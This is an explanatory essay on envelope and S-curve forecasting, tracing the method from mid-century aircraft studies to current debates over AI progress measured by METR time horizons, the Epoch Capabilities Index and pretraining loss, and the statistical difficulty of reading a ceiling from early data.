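# Forecasting AI progress with growth curves and envelopes, and the risk of misjudging the current approach's ceiling

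## What an envelope forecast is

An envelope forecast predicts progress in a field where one technology after another takes the lead. The forecaster treats each technology as a growth curve that eventually flattens, then draws one long curve over the top of them all. If the leading technology is close to its limit and the long curve keeps rising, a new technology has to take over, and the forecaster dates the change to when the long curve passes that limit. Engineers and military planners used the method in the 1960s and 1970s on aircraft, engines and similar machines. People are using the same reasoning again to argue about how long artificial intelligence will keep improving.

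An *approach*, which many writers call a "paradigm", is a family of methods that people improve by the same kind of work. Aircraft with piston engines and propellers are one approach to flying fast, and jets are another. An *S-curve*, or sigmoid, is growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. Its *inflection point* is the moment when growth begins to slow. The *ceiling* is the highest level an approach can reach on a given measure, however long people work on it. The *envelope* is the curve that touches the successive S-curves from above and so shows the best performance by any approach. A *successor* is the approach that takes the lead once an earlier one slows.

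### Where the method came from

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates modern technology forecasting to 1945, when a committee led by the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote *Toward New Horizons*, a report for the US Army Air Forces. Companies took up the practice in the 1960s and 1970s. Much of the later discussion draws on Robert Ayres's *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969). Gonod's *Technological Forecasting* (1990), a survey for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, still treated Ayres's book as the basic literature of the field. Joseph Martino is also cited often, and the National Research Council adapted its definition of the field from his. The Council's version covers the timing of an invention as well as its performance.

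*Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971), a National Materials Advisory Board study for the US Department of Defense, describes two methods that forecasters of the time already used to extend a trend. In simple trend extrapolation, they plotted past performance and carried the line forward, which can give absurd results. If American spending on research and development had kept growing at its mid-1960s rate, it would have exceeded the country's gross national product well before 2000. In "growth analogy", an idea from biology, they chose a limit and fitted a curve that bends towards it. This avoids such absurd results, but the forecast depends on choosing the right limit. Early investigators, for example, mistakenly took the speed of sound as the upper limit for aircraft.

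The envelope was a remedy for this kind of error. A forecaster who studied only propeller aircraft could have seen real signs of slowing, fitted a sensible curve to them, and still missed the jet engine. Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 survey for NATO's aerospace research group, gives the method's main advantage as avoiding the saturation that appears whenever a forecast covers a single technology.

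Some writers at the time claimed that envelopes could reveal coming breakthroughs, but Hetman remarked that the literature had been recycling the same examples for a decade and doubted that there had been much progress. Martino's 1980 overview, *Technological Forecasting*, listed trend extrapolation among the "old standbys" still in wide use and acknowledged that some of the field's techniques had yet to fulfil their promise.

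### How to draw one

To forecast the speed of aircraft, for example, a forecaster first chooses a measure that applies to every approach, such as maximum speed in level flight. A measure that makes sense only for propeller aircraft couldn't be used to compare them with jets. According to *Anticipating the Next Technology* (2021), when a well-chosen performance measure is plotted, the points often fall close to one curve, even though the products come from different manufacturers and follow different designs.

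A measure can also follow a regular trend without being the one that matters. The National Materials Advisory Board observed that if speed had been what mattered in airliners, the wide-bodied "air buses" then coming into service should all have flown at twice the speed of sound. Airlines cared instead about the cost of moving a ton over a mile, and the new aircraft fitted the trend in ton-miles per hour.

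Next, the forecaster plots an S-curve for each generation: propeller aircraft, then turbojets (which compress incoming air with a turbine-driven compressor), then ramjets (which use their forward speed instead). Each curve is usually logistic, so it needs only a ceiling, a growth rate and a midpoint.

Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, explains the S-curve by barriers and breakthroughs. A breakthrough opens a new area of research, which yields large gains at first, then smaller ones as people use up the good ideas, until research reaches the next barrier. His best figures come from oil refining. William Burton's 1913 process for cracking heavy oil into petrol cost $92,000 to develop. The later processes that each brought a significant improvement cost about $7 million, $11 million and $15 million to develop, and performance stopped improving after 1942.

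After plotting the S-curves, the forecaster draws the envelope as a smooth line tangent to each of them. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the envelope is often roughly straight, which means exponential growth. But Hetman added that the envelope itself should be expected to bend over into a logistic curve in the long term.

The last step is to extend the envelope and compare it with the ceiling of the generation now in front. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the best propeller aircraft fly at 600 km/h, that their ceiling is 800 km/h, and that the record has been doubling every 15 years. The time left is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ceiling over the present level:

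15 × log₂(800 / 600) ≈ 6.2 years.

Some other kind of aircraft should hold the record in a little over six years.

That figure is a deadline, and the change should probably come sooner. Where a rising envelope touches an S-curve, the S-curve must be rising too, so an approach has not yet reached its ceiling when it loses the lead. Hetman lists among the method's assumptions that the newer system takes over before the older one has exhausted its possibilities.

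### The record that stopped rising

For decades the airspeed record followed the pattern that an envelope forecast requires. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), describes three or four generations of technology, each of which improved, reached its limits and was replaced by a better one. The replacements then stopped after Eldon Joersz and George Morgan flew a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, at 2,193 miles per hour (about 3,530 km/h) on 28 July 1976. Smithsonian magazine's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History* reported that their record for a piloted jet still stood forty years later, and an account from the US Air Force Materiel Command also says it still stands.

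An envelope drawn through propellers and jets in 1970 would have led forecasters to expect a successor to the jet. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that none came because jets had reached their limit and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. That is plausible, because fast flight is expensive. Ayres notes that the power an aircraft needs climbs steeply near the speed of sound. The supersonic airliner Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as its slower rivals and lost money even at premium fares. A trend line alone does not show what limits a technology. Gonod held that anyone constructing an envelope has to take account of three kinds of limit: absolute constraints set by nature, such as the theoretical limit on a propeller's efficiency, the provisional limits of current technique, and economic constraints.

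The same history looks different under a broader measure of speed. Hetman reproduces a speed chart whose envelope starts with the pony express and trains, passes through cars, piston-engined aircraft and gas turbines, and continues into missiles and chemical rockets. By this measure, people had built things far faster than the Blackbird years before 1976, and the record stalled only because its category excluded them. But the broader envelope eventually failed as a forecast too. It continues to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft, on a time axis labelled as far as 2000, and no nuclear rocket had flown by then.

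### The argument in four premises

Stripped of its graph paper, an envelope forecast is an argument with four premises:

1. On a common measure, each approach improves along an S-curve.
2. Forecasters can locate the ceiling of that curve before the approach reaches it.
3. Observers can tell approaches apart, so there is a definite next one.
4. The best performance across approaches follows a trend that continues.

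The conclusion is that a successor must take over by the date on which the trend passes the present approach's ceiling.

Premises 1 and 2 set a level that the present approach will never exceed. Premise 4 implies that something will exceed it by a date one can calculate, and by premise 3 that something will be a new approach, not an improved version of the old one. The conclusion doesn't identify the successor, and Gonod said bluntly that an envelope curve cannot forecast a breakthrough in processes. He thought the details a forecaster has to collect to draw the curve might be worth more than the curve itself.

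The aircraft example has already shown a problem with each premise. Premise 1 rests on a pattern observed in many cases, which is weaker evidence than a law. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) argues that S-curves are best treated as empirical regularities, and that careless use turns messy and contested processes into "stories of inevitability". The paper is about the adoption of new technologies, but its caution also applies to their performance. Premise 2 was false for the investigators who put the limit at the speed of sound.

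Premise 3 looks safe when the approaches are a propeller and a jet. It is less safe with the Blackbird, whose engines were turbojets that worked partly as ramjets at top speed. Astral Codex Ten lists the plane under ramjets, while Smithsonian magazine calls it a jet. The premise is even less safe with oil refining. One could count the cracking of heavy oil as a single approach with several improvements, or count each process as a separate approach, and the two choices give different curves with different ceilings.

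The forecast depends most on premise 4, which has the least support. Ayres's argument for it appears in *Turning point* (Ayres, 2006), which cites his earlier defence of envelope forecasting. He argues that an economy has a lot of inertia, so the future is more likely than not to continue past trends. The rest of the article explains why he no longer expects exponential economic growth to last the century. He had been cautious about technology for longer. In 1987 he wrote that breakthroughs are not random but that their exact timing is "undoubtedly very difficult to predict", which is awkward for a method meant to produce a date.

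The "must" in the conclusion depends on assuming that the trend continues, and a trend does not cause anyone to invent a jet engine. If the ceiling is real and no successor appears, the trend breaks and premise 4 was false. Someone who is sure of the ceiling but unsure of the trend can therefore forecast a plateau from the same graph. Much of the disagreement about AI is likewise about whether to trust the ceiling or the trend.

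### The argument applied to AI

The AI systems are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In *reasoning training*, a later stage, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach the model to work through problems in steps before it answers. Both stages use *computing power*, the amount of arithmetic that chips perform. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting unseen text, to the size of the model, the quantity of data and the computing power. Pretraining ever larger models is the obvious candidate for an approach in the sense that envelope forecasts use. Under premise 3, it is an open question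 whether reasoning training is a successor to that approach or a further stage of it.

Much of the recent argument concerns one graph, which shows the *time horizons* of AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates it for each major release, and puts it at four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces the graph from METR's public data up to May 2026, and the time horizons appear to grow exponentially.

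One response to such a graph is to trust the trend. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but denies that anyone can tell from this when it will happen. He argues that forecasters who understand the process should model it, and that those who don't should assume the trend will last about as long again as it already has, a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it has lasted seven years and should last about seven more. On the same assumption, the chance of a change within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. This is premise 4 with a rough probability attached, and it doesn't require knowing which approach will produce the progress.

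Others expect a ceiling soon. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to METR's data, treating the contributions of base models (the product of pretraining) and of reasoning separately. In its preferred model, the inflection point for base models fell just after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The same model places the inflection point for reasoning in the near future. The paper's S-curve fits the data better than METR's exponential, but it has more adjustable parameters, which the paper says makes the comparison less than rigorous. People who hold this view rely on premises 1 and 2. They can accept that another approach might restart progress, but they do not count on one arriving on schedule.

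A third attitude is to distrust both readings of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* offers some support for this. It reanalyses METR's data, fits alternative models that yield different time horizons, and checks whether time horizons measure what people take them to measure. If the plotted points depend on the statistical model that produced them, we can't rely much on either a straight line through them or a bend at the end.

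## Which measure of AI capability to plot

Unlike aircraft speed, AI capability has no natural unit, so forecasters plot related quantities they can measure: the share of test questions a model answers correctly, the length of the tasks it completes, a score pooled from many tests, or its error in predicting text. The choice matters for premise 1, which requires an S-curve on a common measure, because the same models can follow an S-curve on one measure and a straight line on another.

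### One series of models, three shapes

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and each model's time horizon is twice the previous one's. Suppose also that a model's odds of success on a task equal its time horizon divided by the task's length. A model with a two-hour horizon then has odds of 2 to 1 on a one-hour task, so it succeeds 67% of the time. These invented models would produce the following record:

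| Model | Time horizon (hours) | Doublings since model 1 | Accuracy on one-hour tasks | Accuracy on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 11% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 67% | 33% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 80% | 50% |
| 7 | 8 | 6 | 89% | 67% |

Progress is exponential when measured in hours and linear when measured in doublings. Accuracy on one-hour tasks follows an S-curve with its inflection point at model 4, so a forecaster who saw only that column could report in year 7 that progress had been slowing for three years. The inflection point comes when the models' ability matches the difficulty of the test, so it comes later on harder tests, such as at model 6 for four-hour tasks.

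Changing the axis can also remove an inflection point. A logistic curve in hours has one, but its logarithm grows ever more slowly from the start. The inflection dates that *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* derives from METR's data therefore apply only to the axis its S-curves use.

### Benchmark accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. In an interview with Filan (2026), *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said that models usually do badly on a benchmark at first. Developers then improve them until scores reach 100% or stall a little below it because the benchmark contains errors. Rein worked on GPQA, a set of roughly PhD-level science questions, which models had nearly saturated by late 2025.

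When scores flatten near the top of a benchmark, the flattening reflects the limits of the test. A stall much lower down would be stronger evidence about the approach, for example if pretrained models stayed at 60% for years on questions that skilled people answer easily. Even then, someone would have to check that the listed answers to the questions the models miss are correct.

Most benchmarks also cover a narrow range of difficulty. Every 2019 model would have scored near zero on a test that separates 2026 models from each other, so that test can't be used to plot an envelope covering both years.

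### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon to express AI performance in human terms. METR first estimates how long each task takes a person with relevant expertise. Rein told Filan that it uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which stops a few very slow people from dominating the estimate. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take seconds. Writing a short script to process a data file takes minutes. One of the hardest tasks in the original set, repairing a neural network after someone had scrambled its embeddings (the numbers it uses to represent words), takes an engineer about eight hours.

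Models then attempt the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve for each one, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can take this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is 50%. The invented models above have β = 1. Anyone who wants more reliability can use the 80% horizon, which is always shorter than h. With β = 1, it is a quarter of h.

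Hours have no upper limit, so a ceiling on this measure would mean that an approach never gets past tasks of a certain length. After reaching it, models could still be improving at problems that are short but hard. Filan noted that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation take about equally long for people who can do them, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out and get closer to measuring the number of actions a task requires, though he admitted this is hard to define precisely.

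The set of tasks can impose its own ceiling. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 METR tasks in that range, all on publicly known topics. A developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks and a smaller selection of models, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, making the trend about a quarter faster without any new progress in AI.

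Within weeks, the larger set was nearly too easy for the best model too. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the range was so wide because the set has few very long tasks and METR has often had to guess how long people would need for them. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. METR can locate the point where a model fails half the time only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

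METR added longer tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, but in March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The 27-hour figure is close to her original forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so it doesn't show whether the revision was a mistake.

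More tasks won't solve every problem with time horizons. Cotra wonders whether the concept breaks down for projects of several weeks, because people can divide them into smaller pieces. If a year-long software project is a bundle of two-week tasks, an agent that reliably handles two-week tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Its time horizon would then jump because of how projects are structured. Cotra expects this probably won't fully work, since the people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

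Much research also lacks a checkable answer. METR's update included some such tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on them, retelling an article in MIT Technology Review. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a 27-hour horizon on checkable work can still have poor judgement about what is worth doing.

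The growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors in the human times were as large as the typical difference between people. The trend could still be distorted if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

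The trend also depends on whether models can write out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures horizons without written reasoning and finds that they double about half as fast as horizons measured with it. The two trends diverge after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

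The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI fits all three to the whole table of results. This lets it compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' results link their benchmarks.

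METR's formula has the same structure, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the task's length in place of D. If the two measures track the same ability, steady gains in ECI will appear as exponential growth in the time horizon, so a graph that looks gradual and one that looks explosive can describe the same progress.

Like IQ, ECI has no true zero, so a model with twice the score isn't twice as capable. It has no maximum either. A ceiling would show up as new models failing to beat old ones on benchmarks that still had room for improvement, so detecting one requires a steady supply of harder benchmarks. People design these with current models in mind, and the index's trend can change when they change what they test. Epoch AI cautions that the metrics on which it found a speed-up in 2024 are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can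 check the answers, so other work may not have sped up as much.

### Pretraining loss

To calculate pretraining loss, a developer runs a model on text it has never seen and records the probability it gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a quarter would have 1.39. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model can compress the information in text.

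A developer can keep testing its models on the same text for years, which avoids the problem of changing tests. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes OpenAI's record as covering 13 models since GPT-3.5 on one fixed sample of the company's own code.

Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. That minimum loss is the ceiling on progress by this measure, and the curve for any approach that keeps improving must eventually flatten as it gets close. The flattening wouldn't prove that the models had stopped becoming more useful. Loss is an average over every word, most of them easy to predict, and a small improvement could come from the few words on which a whole proof depends.

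Loss also leaves out much of what developers now do because, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in ECI with almost no change in loss. The two measures have also diverged in the other direction. OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in early 2026, but there was no matching break in ECI. Techkoll describes a hypothesis from three METR researchers that models also differ in how well they use extra output, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores when loss barely moves.

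Loss is a poor common measure for an envelope, which spans different approaches. It can track progress in pretraining very closely, but it doesn't measure what reasoning training is meant to improve, so it would mislead a forecaster comparing the two.

### Test results and real work

A harsher objection is that test results of any kind exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) bases this objection on data from inside OpenAI and Google.

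OpenAI's data come from its November report *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers research tasks that staff delegate to AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

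In September, OpenAI's previous *Research acceleration* post (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with the rates above, because a system can complete some tasks of that length and still fail most three-hour tasks.

Naam takes estimates that convert ECI benchmark scores into METR time horizons and divides them by the horizons that OpenAI and Google observe internally, at the same 80% success rate. When he matches the models, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress from 2025, the ratios are 111 and 114. He also uses an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These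 last ratios imply that the companies' own horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes.

Twelve minutes seems very short for agents that complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, mostly because it is based on an 80% success threshold. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures, each placed at the geometric midpoint of its range, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure, and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's 27 hours is a 50% horizon, so the like-for-like gap is about 12 times, which is large but far below 133 times.

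The threshold affects the growth rate even more. The March figures give a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By this rough estimate, the 50% horizon doubled every five months between March and October, while the 80% horizon barely changed. That fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. But two points can't determine a curve precisely, and both are far from the 80% level. The Rundown AI adds that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may reflect better choices about what to delegate.

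Naam records critics' replies that ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead, and that some tasks might be impossible. The complaint about ECI has some merit. An 80% horizon must be shorter than a 50% horizon, so it is odd that converting from ECI gives 26.7 hours at 80% in September when METR measured at most 27 hours at 50% in November. METR's use of new and harder tasks may explain part of this, but the conversion probably inflates the ratio. A lead for Anthropic would not explain why OpenAI's models do worse at OpenAI than their ECI scores suggest. Naam also complains that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so outsiders can't check.

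Impossible tasks could lower an agent's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. Some real assignments are impossible because they depend on a missing file or a mistaken idea. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were, it would have no 80% horizon, however capable it became.

Even so, Naam is right that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and he credits METR with recognising this and trying to correct it. The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons is stable. If real-work horizons were always one-twelfth of METR's, they would lag by about 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the current pace. Even a constant factor of 133 would delay them by only about two years. A widening gap is more serious, because real-work horizons would then follow a different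 curve.

### What survives a change of scale

One could go further and argue that none of these scales has meaningful intervals. Physics explains why a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 10 degrees as at 50, but no comparable theory exists for AI capability. Tests can show that one model is better than another, but how much better depends on the scale used.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. If every hour of time horizon represented the same amount of capability, the gain between these two models would exceed all earlier progress in the history of computing. Taking logarithms avoids this absurd result, but so would many other transformations. Exponential growth in hours may even reflect how much longer people take on harder tasks. If each step up in difficulty multiplies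 the time a person needs, the horizon of a model that improves by equal steps will grow exponentially.

ECI has the same problem, because its intervals depend on the logistic formula that Epoch AI assumes. A different formula could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Loss has well-defined units, but it measures only how well a model predicts text.

A forecaster can reasonably answer that the scale only has to suit the forecast's purpose. Employers pay for work by the hour, so the length of task an agent can complete matters to them, much as ton-miles mattered to airlines. But a forecast on that scale is only about task length, so a claim that "AI is growing exponentially" should specify that task length is what is growing.

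A useful test for claims about AI capability in general is whether they would still hold if the axis were stretched or squeezed without changing the order of the models. Claims about exponential growth, inflection points, or an approach being halfway to its ceiling would not. A claim that progress has completely stopped would still hold, because a flat line stays flat however the axis is stretched. So would a claim about when one approach overtakes another, or a comparison of how long two approaches took to climb between the same two levels, since both crossed the same part of the axis.

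A ceiling reflects a limit of the technology, and not just of the scale, only if something could perform above it. A curve that flattens at 100% has no ceiling when the percentages are converted into odds, because 100% becomes infinity. The top speed of propeller aircraft is a limit of the technology, since jets flew faster and would still do so however the speed axis were relabelled.

Premise 1 therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that each approach eventually stops at a level that another could exceed. This is enough for the envelope argument to conclude that further progress will require a successor. But a forecast must also include a date, which depends on the shape of the curve. For example, models 6 and 7 in the table have horizons of four and eight hours. A straight line in hours reaches 16 hours two years after model 7, while a straight line in doublings reaches it after one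 year.

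## Whether a ceiling can be read from the data before it is reached

Premise 2 of an envelope forecast is that forecasters can locate an approach's ceiling before the approach reaches it. Sometimes they can work out the ceiling from its causes, as engineers do with the efficiency of a propeller. Fitting an S-curve to past performance and reading the ceiling off the curve is quicker and requires no knowledge of the technology. But because of the curve's formula, the ceiling it gives is rarely trustworthy until the approach is well on the way to it.

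### What early data reveal

The logistic curve is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where y is performance at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, at which y is exactly half of K. The curve follows from an assumption about how growth slows:

dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/K)

In logistic growth, the proportional growth rate is r(1 − y/K), where y is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate without a ceiling. An approach at 1% of its ceiling grows 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, and an approach at 10% grows 10% more slowly. K affects growth only through y/K, so while that ratio is small, the solution is close to y = Ce^(rt), an exponential with starting level C and no ceiling. Early data are therefore good evidence about r but very poor evidence about K.

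Suppose two approaches start at 1 with the same growth rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. The table shows time in doublings of the plain exponential.

| Doublings | Plain exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 | Gap between the two approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 6% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 | 27% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 | 101% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 | 455% |

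After five doublings, one approach has reached a quarter of its ceiling and the other about 3%. A measurement accurate to within a few per cent would show the difference, but nobody can measure AI capability that precisely. METR (2026) says in a note on the limits of time horizons that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and are wider for recent models. The two curves don't differ by a factor of two until the seventh doubling, when the lower one has already passed its inflection point.

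Remeasuring the same models can also change the apparent growth trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that after METR changed its tasks in January, the time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones makes growth look faster. A revision in the opposite direction could have made growth appear to slow without any change in the models.

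The effect of a ceiling shows up in the newest and strongest models, which METR measures least well. Of the 31 tasks in the new set that last eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. If those estimates are consistently too long or too short, the top of the curve will be too high or too low.

Averaging many measurements reduces random error, but the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate and the starting level, and adjusting these can hide a wrong ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of 100, a growth rate 9% higher and a starting level of 0.95 stays within 7% of the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 through all five doublings. Three doublings later, the first curve has reached 80 and the second 204. By a rough calculation, telling them apart during the first five doublings would take more than 200 independent measurements with METR's historical error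 bars. Some of METR's errors affect all models alike, so the scatter between models is smaller than the error bars suggest. Even with half the scatter, it would take about 60 measurements, and METR's January trend rested on 11 leading models.

### How fitted S-curves go wrong

More precise measurement would solve only part of the problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) points out that three perfect measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve, but only if growth slows in proportion to y/K. The paper replaces the bracket in the growth equation with a general damping term, which starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling by any route. Suppose an approach's growth rate stays constant until it is halfway to its ceiling, then falls steadily. Its early record is a pure exponential whatever the ceiling is, so even infinitely many perfect measurements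 from that period would not reveal the ceiling. A logistic fit to those measurements would still produce a ceiling, but the number would come from the choice of formula, a result the paper calls "spurious certainty".

Realistic systems can produce matching early data and then diverge. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in populations where 10% of people belonged to one group and 90% to another, with different levels of immunity and incubation periods. Case numbers in the two epidemics matched for 18 days and then diverged widely, because the early cases had provided little information about the larger group. Adoption of new products can follow the same pattern if early adopters differ from everyone else.

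They also fitted logistic curves at successive stages of a simulated epidemic. Until the real inflection point, at about day 20, each fit placed it close to the date of the forecast. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so a fit that places that point at the present puts the ceiling at about twice the present level. Sandberg and colleagues observed this tendency in early estimates, and the true ceiling was often far higher.

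Sandberg and colleagues' real-world examples include oil and COVID-19. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters kept predicting an imminent world peak for decades while production rose. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. These are selected failures, and Sandberg and colleagues admit that they had no comprehensive set of COVID-19 forecasts, so the examples don't show how often the method fails.

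Simulations can better show whether early data reveal a ceiling, because the person running them knows the true ceiling. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on energy forecasting, generated 10,000 logistic curves for each stage of growth. Each had 50 yearly observations and random noise of about 10%, and Wagenvoort fitted them with a method suited to that kind of noise. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 times the true value, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55 times the true value. The median estimate of the inflection point was seven years ahead, when the true point was ten. The bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve.

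The estimates of the growth rate were nearly right throughout. A curve with too low a ceiling can still match past data closely if its growth is slightly faster and its inflection point earlier. Wagenvoort found similar biases with other kinds of noise and with the Gompertz curve, an S-curve whose inflection point comes at 37% of the ceiling instead of half.

The scatter depended heavily on the fitting method. Wagenvoort also fitted the curves by ordinary least squares in raw units, which assumes equally large errors at every level, although the simulated errors grew with the level. The median estimate at 5% was then 0.7 of the true ceiling, which looks better, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. A forecaster with only one dataset would get just one of these estimates.

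The two studies differ on how strong the bias is. When the present level is 5% of the true ceiling, an estimate of 40% of that ceiling is eight times the present level, not twice. Wagenvoort's forecasters had 50 fairly clean observations that followed the assumed formula, so they could tell from their fits that the inflection point was still some years away. AI forecasters have fewer, noisier observations and can't be sure that these follow the assumed formula. Both studies mainly concern epidemics and product adoption, but the statistical problem depends only on the curve's shape and the noise, so it also applies to performance.

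### What a forecaster can do about it

Sandberg and colleagues' simplest remedy is not to forecast from sigmoid fits. They concede that this is impractical for people who have to make decisions, and recommend learning as much as possible about the process behind the curve. In one test, they estimated the ceiling from five noisy points on the first part of a curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they already knew it. This result is weaker than it looks because they assumed from the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so their average guess before seeing any data was already 1.

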